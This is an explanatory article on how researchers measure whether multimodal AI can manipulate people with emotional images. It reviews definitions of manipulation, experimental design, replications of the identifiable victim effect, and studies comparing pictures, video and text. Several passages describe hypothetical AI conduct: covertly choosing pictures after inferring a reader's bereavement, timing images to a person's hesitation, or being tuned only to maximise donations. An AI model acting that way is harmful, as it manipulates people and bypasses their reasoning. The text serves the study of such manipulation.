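# Measuring whether multimodal AI can manipulate people with emotional images

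## Manipulation, persuasion and how each is measured

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images and speech. Asked for a flood appeal, such a model can write the letter and, in the same reply, make a photorealistic picture of a child standing in brown water. Charities, advertisers and political campaigns used emotional pictures long before AI existed, but one system can now produce the words and the picture together, at little cost, and tailor both to the person who will see them. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems change what people believe and do, mostly with text. With emotional pictures, as with text, the questions are whether they influence people and whether they do so through manipulation.

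Suppose a woman reads the flood appeal and gives five dollars. Her gift doesn't show whether the picture mattered, since she might have given after reading the words alone. To find out, a researcher has to show the same letter to two groups of similar people, with the picture for one group and without it for the other, and compare what they give. Comparing the illustrated letter with no letter at all would measure the effect of the whole appeal, not the picture's share. A version with a calm picture of the same child also helps, because any picture may catch the eye, and only comparing the calm child with the distressed one isolates the effect of the distress.

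A clean comparison can show that a picture persuaded people to donate more, but it doesn't show whether the picture manipulated them.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Deception is a form of manipulation in which someone instils a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because the person cannot reasonably refuse, for example when threatened with violence.

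In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion, and they distinguish coercion from manipulation. An employer who threatens to fire staff who give nothing to the flood fund is coercing them, but they understand what is happening and could explain it afterwards. People who feel manipulated do not fully understand why they acted as they did.

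El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people to change or reinforce a belief, preference or behaviour, if it does so by exploiting biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if this is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decisions. An output can meet these conditions without changing anyone's mind, and the definition doesn't require the model to intend anything. By contrast, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein limits manipulation to intentional efforts in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015). The difference matters for image generators because few people would confidently say that one has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) includes an intermediate proposal by Michael Klenk that manipulators are negligent, in that they disregard whether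 their method reveals any reason for people to do what the manipulator wants. A model tuned only to maximise donations would nearly fit this description.

El-Sayed and colleagues studied only text, though they expected parts of their work to apply to voice and realistic synthetic pictures. They acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. A charity letter that pairs accurate flood statistics with a picture of a weeping child may combine the two in a similar way.

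### The dispute over emotional appeals

In *Nudging Charitable Giving*, Hobbs (2017) rejects the view that an appeal is manipulative simply because it aims to stir feeling. Hobbs attributes a view of this kind to Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen, who treat emotional requests for donations as attempts to interfere with rational deliberation. Even a bare statement of how many children die of poverty each day will upset most readers, and Hobbs argues that it should, because moral deliberation includes feeling. A reader who felt nothing would not be reasoning any better. Hobbs still allows that highly emotive campaigns can interfere with deliberation.

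On this view, a photograph can convey something true about suffering that a number conveys badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a similar example of graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which do not seem obviously manipulative even when the viewer learns no new fact. But accepting that emotional appeals can be rational does not settle which of them are manipulative, and philosophers have drawn that line in quite different places.

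Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, attention and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Sorrow at a real child's hunger suits the situation, but crushing guilt over a flood that the reader did nothing to cause may not. Attention is the harder case for charity pictures, because one face can draw it away from everyone else the money might reach. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more to one specific person than to unnamed or statistical victims. Philosophers also disagree about whose standards decide what is suitable. Noggle's early version used the manipulator's own, while others use objective ones.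 For an AI model, objective standards look like the only workable choice, since nobody can readily say which emotions the model considers fitting.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They object to Noggle's account with the example of a martini lover who ought not to drink. Friends who keep showing the drinker fine martinis create a desire that falls short of the ideal, but they don't manipulate, because the drinker can see what they are doing and can resist or give in. Friends who quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain, knowing the drinker will come across them, do manipulate, even though they lead the drinker to a better decision. By this standard, a sad poster with a charity's logo on it is not manipulative, but a model is manipulative if it infers from a chat that the reader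 has lost a child and chooses its picture accordingly without saying so.

Noggle (2021) replies in *Manipulation in Politics* that plenty of manipulation happens in the open, such as guilt trips, which people usually notice. He also cites the 1964 "Daisy" television advert, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. He finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear, yet scholars often treat it as a clear example of manipulation.

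Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection, and he leaves "sufficiently" open on purpose. A vivid public campaign against texting while driving is not necessarily manipulative by this standard. Context also matters, since everyone knows what an advert is for. Sunstein suggests that people who have been manipulated often feel justly betrayed once they learn the full story. Researchers could look for this sign during debriefing, after revealing what the experiment really tested, by asking participants whether they would still make the gift. The answers would be evidence but not proof, because Sunstein's standard is whether the influence sufficiently engaged people's judgement, and people can be wrong about that.

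The view that stirring emotion is enough for manipulation seems the weakest, because it would count an honest photograph of a famine as manipulative. But the Daisy advert makes it hard to argue that a picture containing no falsehood is never manipulative. The remaining disagreement is about pictures that are truthful and openly emotional, and an experimenter who calls one manipulative has to state which standard it fails.

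### True, staged and synthetic pictures

Much of the disagreement goes away when the picture misrepresents something, so it helps to know where the picture came from. Suppose a photographer took the picture of the child at the flood last week, and nothing in it is false. It can still mislead by selection if most families have already reached dry ground and the charity shows only the child in the water. Sunstein describes a similar political advert, in which the campaign uses accurate quotations out of context to make an opponent look ridiculous and scary.

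A staged picture of a child acting as a flood victim misleads viewers if they think the child is a real victim. Most people expect actors in a car advert, but readers of a flood appeal letter probably assume that the picture shows someone from the flood. If they do, they believe something false, even if the letter describes the damage accurately.

A clearly labeled synthetic picture need not create any false belief about the child, provided readers notice and understand the label. They may still feel sad, much as people cry at films. The complaint about deception then no longer applies, but the argument about emotion is unchanged.

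The same synthetic picture becomes deceptive if its label is replaced with a caption giving a name, an age and a lost home. Noggle could object to the false belief, Susser and colleagues to the hidden means, and Sunstein to a trick that will leave donors feeling used. Experimenters can test the label's effect by showing two groups an identical image and varying only the label. Any difference in donations beyond chance must then come from the information in the label.

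### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of text conversations, distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning and, by the study's definition, is present even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only when the attempt succeeds and leads the target to believe or do something against their own interests.

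Donations are hard to fit into this scheme because every gift costs the giver money, yet few people would call a gift to an honest flood fund a harm. Hobbs notes that techniques for raising donations do not aim to make the donor better off, and that the basic rights of the global poor provide a strong initial justification for using them. Von Oldenburg-Ruehle, Engelen and Archer, in *Nudging Charitable Giving*, find that most concerns about such techniques are ultimately about autonomy, which is a matter of process. So when a picture misleads people into supporting a good charity, the objection is mainly to the process, but if the charity is fake, the outcome is clearly harmful too. The people in the pictures also have interests, which donation totals do not measure. MacQuillin, Crombie and Smyth (2022), in *The sweetest songs*, describe a long argument among fundraisers over whether the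 money that distressing images are said to raise can justify stereotyping the people shown and robbing them of dignity.

Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind measure the two harms separately, as propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. The researchers measure it by counting manipulative cues, which are tactics a judge can identify in the model's output, such as an appeal to guilt or fear. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the AI, compared with a control group. In an invented example, model A appeals to guilt in 60 of 200 letters, a propensity of 30%, and its readers donate no more than the control group. Model B does so in only 10 of 200 letters, or 5%, and its readers donate noticeably more. Model A therefore has higher propensity but lower efficacy than model B. In their own data,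 the researchers found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

Efficacy alone does not establish manipulation, because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments, manipulative cues or both. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Propensity is difficult to measure in pictures because someone must decide whether tears or a direct gaze is a cue before anyone can count cues, and that decision raises the dispute over emotional appeals again.

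### How an experiment measures a change

Random assignment means chance decides who sees which version. In an invented example, a charity sends its illustrated letter to past donors and its plain letter to strangers. The past donors give more, and the charity wrongly credits the picture. If it had tossed a coin for each name on the list, each group would have had roughly the same number of past donors.

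People in the control condition receive either no persuasion or a plainer form of it, and that choice determines which effect the trial measures. Suppose 10% of people donate with no letter, 24% with a plain letter and 30% with an illustrated one. Comparing the illustrated letter with no letter gives the effect of the whole appeal, 20 percentage points, while comparing it with the plain letter gives the effect of adding the picture, 6 points.

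Many studies ask for an opinion before the message and again after it. In an invented example, people rate the urgency of flood relief on a 100-point scale. Those who see the words with a picture move from 50 to 58, and those who read only the words move from 50 to 55. The picture therefore accounts for three points of the rise, but without the words-only control group, all eight would have been attributed to it. Asking beforehand may also give away the purpose of the study or lead people to stick to their first answer.

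Studies can measure attitudes, which people report, or behavioural outcomes, which are what people do. For example, a participant might rate her willingness to help at 80 out of 100 and then keep all of a $3 bonus that she could have donated. A research note from ERNOP (2026), a European network for research on philanthropy, describes work on sad faces in charity adverts. The faces increased viewers' sympathy but also their sense that the charity was manipulating them. These two effects cancelled out, so donations did not change, though viewers' opinion of the campaign got worse. Measuring only sympathy would have made the sad faces look effective.

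A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. Suppose a trial has 500 people in each group, and 150 donate after the illustrated letter (30%) and 120 after the plain one (24%). The difference is 6 percentage points. Chance alone produces some difference between any two groups, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Here the interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, so the picture probably increased donations, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

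An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, where the odds are the number of people who gave divided by the number who did not. With the same invented figures, the odds are 150/350, or 0.43, for the illustrated letter and 120/380, or 0.32, for the plain one, so the odds ratio is about 1.36. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios are easy to misread. If only 2% of people gave after the plain letter, an odds ratio of 1.36 would mean that about 2.7% gave after the illustrated one, an increase of less than one percentage point.

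For ratings and sums of money, researchers often use the standardised effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary:

d = (average with picture − average without picture) / standard deviation

In a hypothetical study, sympathy ratings average 62 with the picture and 56 without it, with a standard deviation of 20, so d is 6/20, or 0.3. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the picture group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it removes the original units. A charity deciding whether to print pictures will want to know the effect on donations in dollars.

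### Making, choosing and using a picture

The question of whether AI can manipulate people with images covers several abilities that need different tests. One is making the image. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) notes that image generators can already automate the production of tailored persuasive pictures at lower cost. To test this ability, researchers can show people the same text with a model's picture and with a photographer's, then compare the donations.

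A model that cannot generate images may still be good at choosing them. Researchers typically ask a vision-language model, which reads images together with text, how persuasive a picture is. For *PVP* (2025), a dataset about personalised visual persuasion, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an image, a message and scores for a viewer's personal values, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how willing it would be, in that viewer's place, to follow the message. This rating is a prediction, so the model chooses well only if real viewers respond more to the pictures it prefers than to pictures drawn at random from the same pool.

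In conversation, a model can choose when to show an image and respond to the person's reaction. El-Sayed and colleagues single out live exchange as a source of new risk because a system can adjust its approach to each reply and can move someone in steps too small to notice. For example, a model might hold a picture back until the other person hesitates. An experiment could let a model send pictures to one group and only words to another, but the model will probably also write differently when it has a picture to refer to, so the comparison would mix the effect of the picture with that of the new wording. Researchers can avoid this by scripting the words and sending the picture at a fixed point, but they then can't measure the effect of letting the model choose the moment, which may account for much of its advantage.

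## The identifiable victim effect and attempts to replicate it

Charities that put one suffering child on a poster rely on the identifiable victim effect. The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in 1968, when he wrote that a particular person's death stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, but that most of this feeling disappears when deaths are statistical. A standard example is Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000, which could have paid for preventive care that saved hundreds of other children.

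Experiments on this effect usually include a photograph of the identified victim, so they are directly relevant to whether an emotional picture changes what people give. For more than a decade, this research seemed to be good evidence that it can. Larger studies have since mostly failed to find the effect on giving, although some found that pictures and stories upset people.

### Rokia and the millions

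The best-known experiment is reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). An experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in the student centre of a Pennsylvania university and offered them $5 to fill in a survey about technology products. Afterwards each person received five one-dollar bills, an envelope and a letter asking for donations to Save the Children, and could privately put any of the money in the envelope. The charity received the donations.

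One version of the letter listed facts about hunger in Africa, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that any donation would go to her. People who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about Rokia gave $2.83.

Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In that half, gifts averaged $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. Learning about the effect removed it, but only by reducing gifts to Rokia.

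The researchers found the same pattern without giving participants any lesson. In an experiment with 159 people, those who saw only Rokia's letter gave an average of $2.38, those who saw only the statistics gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. In another experiment, 165 people first answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but the type of question made no difference to donations for statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy for an identified victim is a quick emotional response that deliberate thought weakens.

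If so, Rokia's letter would come close to manipulation in Sunstein's sense, since it would raise more money only if readers didn't stop to reflect. But Small and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct amount to give. People who give more to Rokia than to the millions are inconsistent, but they could be giving her too much or giving the millions too little.

It is also impossible to tell how much of the $1.66 gap came from the photograph. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) lists four differences between the two letters: Rokia's had a picture, told a story instead of listing facts, explained how the money would help, and dealt only with a child, whereas the statistics also covered adults. In the first experiment, readers of Rokia's letter did not report significantly stronger feelings than readers of the statistics, though their feelings were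 more closely correlated with how much they gave.

### Identification without a picture

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tested identification without a photograph, name or story. Students at Carnegie Mellon University played a game in which everyone received $10 in tokens and half the players then lost theirs. Players who kept their tokens could share them with a loser, identified only by a number. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it just afterwards gave $2.12.

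The researchers then tested the idea at shopping centres and an airport in Pittsburgh, where 234 people earned $5 for a survey and read an appeal from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. Everyone read about the same four families. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, but readers weren't told which one. In the other it had yet to choose. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

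These comparisons are much cleaner than the one with Rokia because only one fact differed between versions. But the evidence is not overwhelming, since chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in fifty in the game and one time in twenty in the field study. If the effect is real, some of Rokia's advantage may have come from her being a definite person, whatever her face looked like.

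Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, added identifying details one at a time. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give towards a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. The total cost was 1.5 million shekels, then about $300,000, in both cases. Some students read only that the patients were children, while others also learned their ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph.

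For the group of eight, the average stayed between 43 and 47 shekels whatever the students knew. For a single child, it was 47 shekels with no details, 26 with an age, 73 with an age and name, and 84 with the photograph as well. Only the version with the photograph differed reliably from the version with no details, but those two versions also differed in whether they gave the child's age and name. Comparing 84 with 73 shekels isolates the effect of the photograph, since those two groups differed in nothing else. With about 30 people in each group and a standard deviation of around 100 shekels, a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

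Kogut and Ritov explain the difference between one child and eight by arguing that people see a single person as a coherent unit, which makes it easier to imagine that person's situation and feel distress. In a second experiment, students reported the most distress over a single identified child, and a third experiment repeated the main result with real donations. *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) also supports the wider idea. It combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims tended to attract less help, though any such average depends on which studies researchers managed to publish.

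### The average effect and publication bias

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average effect of r = .05. Here r is the correlation between the kind of appeal people saw and how much they helped, where 0 means the appeal made no difference. When two groups are the same size and r is small, the standardised effect size d is about twice r. In the Rokia experiments, individual gifts out of $5 had a standard deviation of roughly $2, which gives a simple conversion:

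difference in gifts ≈ 2 × r × standard deviation = 2 × 0.05 × $2 = $0.20

Lee and Feeley's average effect would be about 20 cents per person in an experiment like the one with Rokia. The original gap of $1.66 corresponds to an r of nearly .4.

Even 20 cents may be too high because of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. Suppose a picture really adds 20 cents and forty laboratories test it, each with 30 people per group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about $1.03 to be statistically significant, and about two of the forty laboratories will find one that large by luck. If journals publish only those two studies, readers will think the picture adds more than a dollar, even though no laboratory faked its results.

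Statisticians can look for signs of publication bias, such as small studies with larger effects than big ones, and estimate what the average would be without it. Maximilian Maier, Wong and Gilad Feldman did so with the studies that Lee and Feeley had collected. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found moderate evidence of publication bias and a corrected average of r = .002, with a 95% interval from 0 to .004. If 1,000 people each had $5 to give, r = .05 would bring in an extra $200 and r = .002 an extra $8, which is less than one cent per person. The reanalysis also found that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

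The largest studies give similar results even without a correction. One with 12,802 participants had an effect of r = .004, or under two cents on the same scale.

An average can hide a real effect in some kinds of appeal. Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly with a single victim, or with a photographed child who was poor and bore little responsibility for the need. Rokia fits that description, as does the child in a typical flood appeal. But these patterns come from the same published studies, so selective publication could have produced them too, which makes new experiments with photographs a better test.

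### The replications

Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated Small and colleagues' work. They found no support for the effect, according to FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, part of an online atlas of replications. The kind of victim explained none of the variation in giving, and the upper end of the interval around that estimate was 0.3%. On the scale used above, 0.3% is a gap of about 22 cents, so the result contradicts the original gap of $1.66 but not a very small effect.

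Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, 1,835 of whom passed the checks set in advance. Participants imagined they had just earned $5 and chose how much to give towards a child's treatment. They would have given $2.75 to a single child with a name, an age and a photograph, and $2.85 to a single child without these details. Identifying the children made no difference for groups of eight either, and it did not raise participants' distress.

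In dollar terms, the 95% interval for the single child runs from about 46 cents less with identification to about 26 cents more. The interval includes Lee and Feeley's 20-cent effect, which would take thousands of participants to detect, but excludes the effect Kogut and Ritov reported in the original experiment, which would be about $1.24 on this scale.

Majumder and colleagues worry that their $5 limit may have hidden an increase, because many participants chose the maximum. The limit seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Small and Loewenstein used the same one in Pittsburgh and still found a difference, even though 49% of people gave all $5 when the family had already been chosen. The online participants also gave roughly 50 cents less when the researchers described the identified children as Russian instead of American, so the measure could detect a modest effect.

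### Could the replications have missed the effect?

One defence is that people answer carelessly when no money is at stake. Two other sets of experiments help test this. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) compares donations to identified and unidentified African children, first with imaginary money in Germany and then with real money in Oregon. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies of imaginary donations, with 7,996 people in total. In the first, Americans read a request for Christmas presents for 20 poor kindergarten children, with or without a photograph of one girl.

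| Experiment | Money | People compared | Average gift, identified | Average gift, not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, first experiment, no lesson | Real | About 60 | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Small and colleagues, third experiment | Real | About 106 | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Dickert and colleagues, Oregon, one child | Real | 84 | $2.76 | $3.26 |
| Kogut and Ritov, one child, photograph or no details | Imaginary | About 62 | 84 shekels | 47 shekels |
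| Dickert and colleagues, Germany, one child | Imaginary | 85 | €64 | €33 |
| Majumder and colleagues, one child | Imaginary | 464 | $2.75 | $2.85 |
| Moche and colleagues, first study | Imaginary | 984 | $64.20 | $72.64 |

Imaginary money cannot explain the failures by itself, because the effect also appeared with imaginary money in Jerusalem and Germany. Sample size separates the results better than the type of money does. All but one of the comparisons with about 100 people or fewer favour the identified victim, and neither of the large ones does. Publication bias tends to produce this pattern.

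The defence could still hold, though, because the Oregon experiment is the only failure in the table with real money, and it was too small to rule out a true effect of a dollar in either direction. Outside the table, Hart and colleagues cite an experiment by Lesner and Rasmussen in which direct-mail appeals did equally well with an identified victim and with statistics.

Another defence is that the replications changed the materials. Majumder and colleagues used the original photographs but distorted them slightly so that nobody could recognise the children. Hart and colleagues deliberately changed more, to remove the differences between Rokia's letter and the statistics. They gave 1,085 Americans the same story about either Rokia or girls across Kenya, and paired each version with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate.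 Neither the number of victims nor the image had a significant effect on donations, feelings, support for aid policies or willingness to volunteer. The researchers used photographs of three children, so one unappealing picture can't explain the result.

This is the most direct test of a photograph's effect in this dispute, though Hart and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small to detect an effect the size of Lee and Feeley's average. If Rokia's advantage was real, it may have come from the story, the promise that the money would go to her, or all the differences together. The original finding would then hold, but it would not be evidence that the picture caused the advantage.

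However, Majumder and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Morvinski and Gordon-Hecker in which adding a photograph increased donations. The results still did not fit the idea that one victim attracts more help than many.

The photograph's failure to raise gifts probably can't be explained by paid online participants being distracted or mainly wanting the money, because they were presumably reading the appeal. When Moche and colleagues asked some participants what they would give to one child before asking what they would give to all 20, the average gift to the 20 rose from $47 to $90.

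A stronger version of this defence is that the settings differed. Small and colleagues' participants were holding five dollars in cash that they had just earned, while the person who had paid them stood nearby. Nobody in the online studies by Majumder, Hart or Moche and their colleagues was in that position. Repeating the Rokia experiment in person, with cash and ten times as many people, would settle whether the setting matters.

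### Mental images that move people but not their money

Dickert and colleagues proposed that a name and photograph help people form a clearer mental image of a victim, which increases sympathy and, in turn, giving. In their German experiment, people who saw identified children reported more coherent mental images, those with more coherent images felt more sympathy, and those with more sympathy gave more. These relationships were weak, with standardised strengths of .20, .17 and .29. Their product is about .01, so the full sequence can explain very little of the difference in giving.

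In the Oregon experiment, which used real money, participants again formed clearer mental images of identified children, and clearer images again went with more sympathy, but sympathy no longer predicted donations. The best predictor was how much people thought they would regret not donating. In both experiments the researchers measured imagery and sympathy but did not manipulate them, so they could not rule out that sympathetic people simply form clearer images.

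Moche and colleagues tried to strengthen the images directly. In a study with 1,500 people, those who saw the photograph of a kindergarten child also had to imagine the child on Christmas Day without a present and describe where the child was, the child's expression and what they could hear. Average distress rose from 3.9 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and sympathy rose as well, but willingness to give did not change.

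The imagining task probably had a larger effect than the photograph here. In an earlier study without the task, distress was 3.9 with no photograph and 3.8 with one. It reached 4.5 only when participants also read a short story about Laura, a four-year-old whose parents could not afford presents. Even then, the increase in donations was not statistically significant.

In another study, Moche and colleagues used material that had produced the effect before, a letter from parents about their daughter who had died of cancer, with her name, age and picture. People who read the letter felt more distress than people who read general information about the hospital, but they would have given less ($56 against $71). The study doesn't isolate the effect of identification, because the letter replaced information about the hospital's work and no donation could help the girl, but it does show that a picture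 and story can upset people more while raising less money.

Asking people about their feelings can change how much they give. In the study with the imagining task, people who rated their emotions first would have given $60, while those who answered the donation question first would have given $46. An experimenter who measures distress before donations may therefore raise donations in every group and wrongly attribute some of the questionnaire's effect to the appeal.

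### Sad faces and matching words

Deborah Small and Nicole Verrochi reported in 2009 that people were more sympathetic and gave more when the child in a charity advert looked sad rather than happy or neutral. They explained this by emotional contagion, in which viewers begin to feel the sadness they see and then sympathize with the person. Deliberate thought weakened the effect, as it did with Rokia. The later work in the ERNOP note found no such increase in donations.

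The text beside the face may partly explain these mixed results. Alexander Genevsky of the Rotterdam School of Management and colleagues paired smiling or distressed faces with hopeful or urgent messages. Erasmus University's *Donors give more when photos and words match in emotional tone* reports that people gave more when the two matched. A distressed face raised more beside a warning about starvation than beside a promise of a healthy future, and the reverse was true for a smiling face. Some of the experiments used imaginary budgets, but in others participants had $10 of real money and could keep whatever they didn't give.

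Genevsky and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they decided. Matching appeals produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and more activity there predicted more giving. People also reported feeling more positive when face and text matched, even when both were sad. This fits poorly with a simple contagion account, in which viewers give because the picture has made them sad.

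If a face's effect depends on how well it matches the text, the same sad face might increase donations when added to an urgent letter but reduce them when added to a hopeful one. An experimenter who tests only one letter could easily mistake the effect of the match for an effect of the face alone. Testing each face with each text is safer, including for synthetic faces, which a model can adjust to suit the text it has written.

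### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

The most striking evidence that a picture can affect people comes from outside the laboratory. By September 2015, the war in Syria had killed an estimated 250,000 people. On 2 September, photographs of Alan Kurdi, a young Syrian boy lying dead on a Turkish beach, began to spread online. More than 20 million people saw them on social media, and the next day they filled front pages around the world.

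The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month earlier, so researchers can treat the photograph as a natural experiment, comparing behaviour before and after an event they did not control. The fund received an average of 34,284 Swedish kronor a day in the week before the photograph appeared and 1,908,437 kronor a day in the week after, about 55 times as much. Most of the increase came from more people giving, as the number of donations rose more than 100-fold while the average gift fell by roughly half.

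The surge in donations faded quickly. The daily average fell to 404,626 kronor in the second week, and by the sixth it was 57,990, no longer reliably different from the level before the photograph. The need remained, with between 36,000 and 40,000 Syrian refugees a month seeking asylum in Sweden throughout the period. Monthly donations lasted longer. New sign-ups rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and nearly all of these people were still donors the following January.

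A 55-fold increase is hard to reconcile with experiments in which a photograph adds between nothing and 20 cents. Attention may explain part of the difference. Everyone in an experiment is shown the appeal, so a picture can only affect how much they give. The photograph of Kurdi also drew millions of people's attention to Syrian refugees, and worldwide Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply at the same time. A charity whose letters go unopened might therefore gain more from a picture than these experiments suggest.

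The comparison also has no control group. The photograph appeared alongside intense news coverage, political argument and friends urging one another to help, so nobody can say how much people would have given if newspapers had reported the boy's death without the photograph. People remember this case because the response was so large. Other photographs of refugee children in danger appeared over the following months, and little seemed to change.

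## Pictures, video and voice compared with words alone

The surge in donations after Alan Kurdi's photograph was published had no control group. Experiments can provide one by giving some people a message in words and others the same message with a picture, a video or a voice. Most of these experiments concern politics, news or shopping rather than charity. Pictures and video have usually added little to a detailed text, though the result depends on the topic and on whether researchers measure people's opinion of the message or its effect on them.

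### Holding the message constant

Suppose a fundraising letter reports that a flood has reached a village school, and a picture beside it shows how deep the water is, how many children are standing in it and how young they look. If the letter raises more money with the picture than without it, the sight of the children may have moved people, or people may have learned that the flood was worse than they had imagined.

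*Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which describes a collection of films for research on moral judgement, raises the same difficulty for any comparison of text with video. Readers have to imagine details that a written scene leaves out and a video shows, so readers and viewers may be reacting to somewhat different events.

A picture can also convey a false fact that isn't in the text. *Seeing is Deceiving?* used an AI image model to make crowds in protest pictures larger or smaller. Compared with the unmodified pictures, participants gave higher estimates for the enlarged crowds and lower estimates for the reduced ones.

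Researchers can try to hold the message constant by reducing a video to its transcript. This keeps the words the same, but readers lose everything that only the pictures showed. Researchers can also describe the pictures in the text, which keeps more of the information the same but makes the text longer and may point out details that viewers would miss.

The right text to compare with a picture depends on the question. A charity deciding whether to illustrate a letter wants to know the whole effect of adding the picture, including the effect of anything readers learn from it. A researcher who suspects that a picture of a flood manipulates people needs a text that also states what the picture shows, such as the depth of the water. The depth is a good reason to donate, so only an effect that remains once readers know it could come from bypassing their reasoning.

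### Political video before generative AI

In 2021 Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues at MIT published two experiments comparing video with transcripts, involving 7,609 Americans. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, one experiment used 48 political adverts and the other 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each clip, participants watched it, read the transcript or received no information. Those who watched were modestly more likely than those who read to believe that the events had happened. Video's advantage over text in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

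The researchers concluded that video is not much more persuasive than text. But they also found that the difference between watching and reading was about as large as the difference between reading and getting nothing. Video could therefore have had about twice the effect of text, though that effect may still be small.

As with the Kurdi photograph, attention may matter more outside the laboratory. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that video may attract more attention than text when people scroll through a newsfeed.

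Video did somewhat better than text in a Dutch health trial that measured more than opinions. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes an online obesity prevention programme that adults received as either video or text. Both groups ate fewer calories than a control group, but only the video group ended up with a lower body mass index than the control group. Neither group exercised more. This is weak evidence that video beat text, because when researchers compare each programme with a control group, one can show a statistically significant effect and the other not, even if the two are nearly equal.

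### AI-generated pictures and video

Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments*, used generative AI to write arguments and illustrate them. The arguments covered both sides of five controversial topics, and each appealed to either logic or emotion. The researchers ran one user study to find the picture that best matched each argument, and another to compare how persuasive the arguments seemed with and without a picture. The pictures appeared to make the arguments more persuasive, but the effect varied by topic.

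That variation may reflect differences between the pictures more than between the topics. The materials that Quadras and colleagues published contain four pictures per topic, one for each combination of side and strategy, so one poor picture could noticeably lower a topic's average. The gains also come from pictures the researchers had selected as the best match for each argument, so a model's first attempt might do worse.

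*Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports an experiment on foreign policy attitudes. Each participant either watched an AI-generated video or read one of three texts: a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone, or a short text. The video's effects were indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to provoke the strongest emotions and shift policy preferences the most. The video and both long texts outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

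The video moved people more than the short text did, but the long text did just as well as the video, so the extra detail was probably responsible. Without the long text for comparison, the researchers might have credited the moving pictures. It's less clear whether the still images helped, because doing marginally better than the video doesn't establish that they did better than the long text alone.

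### Perceived and actual persuasion

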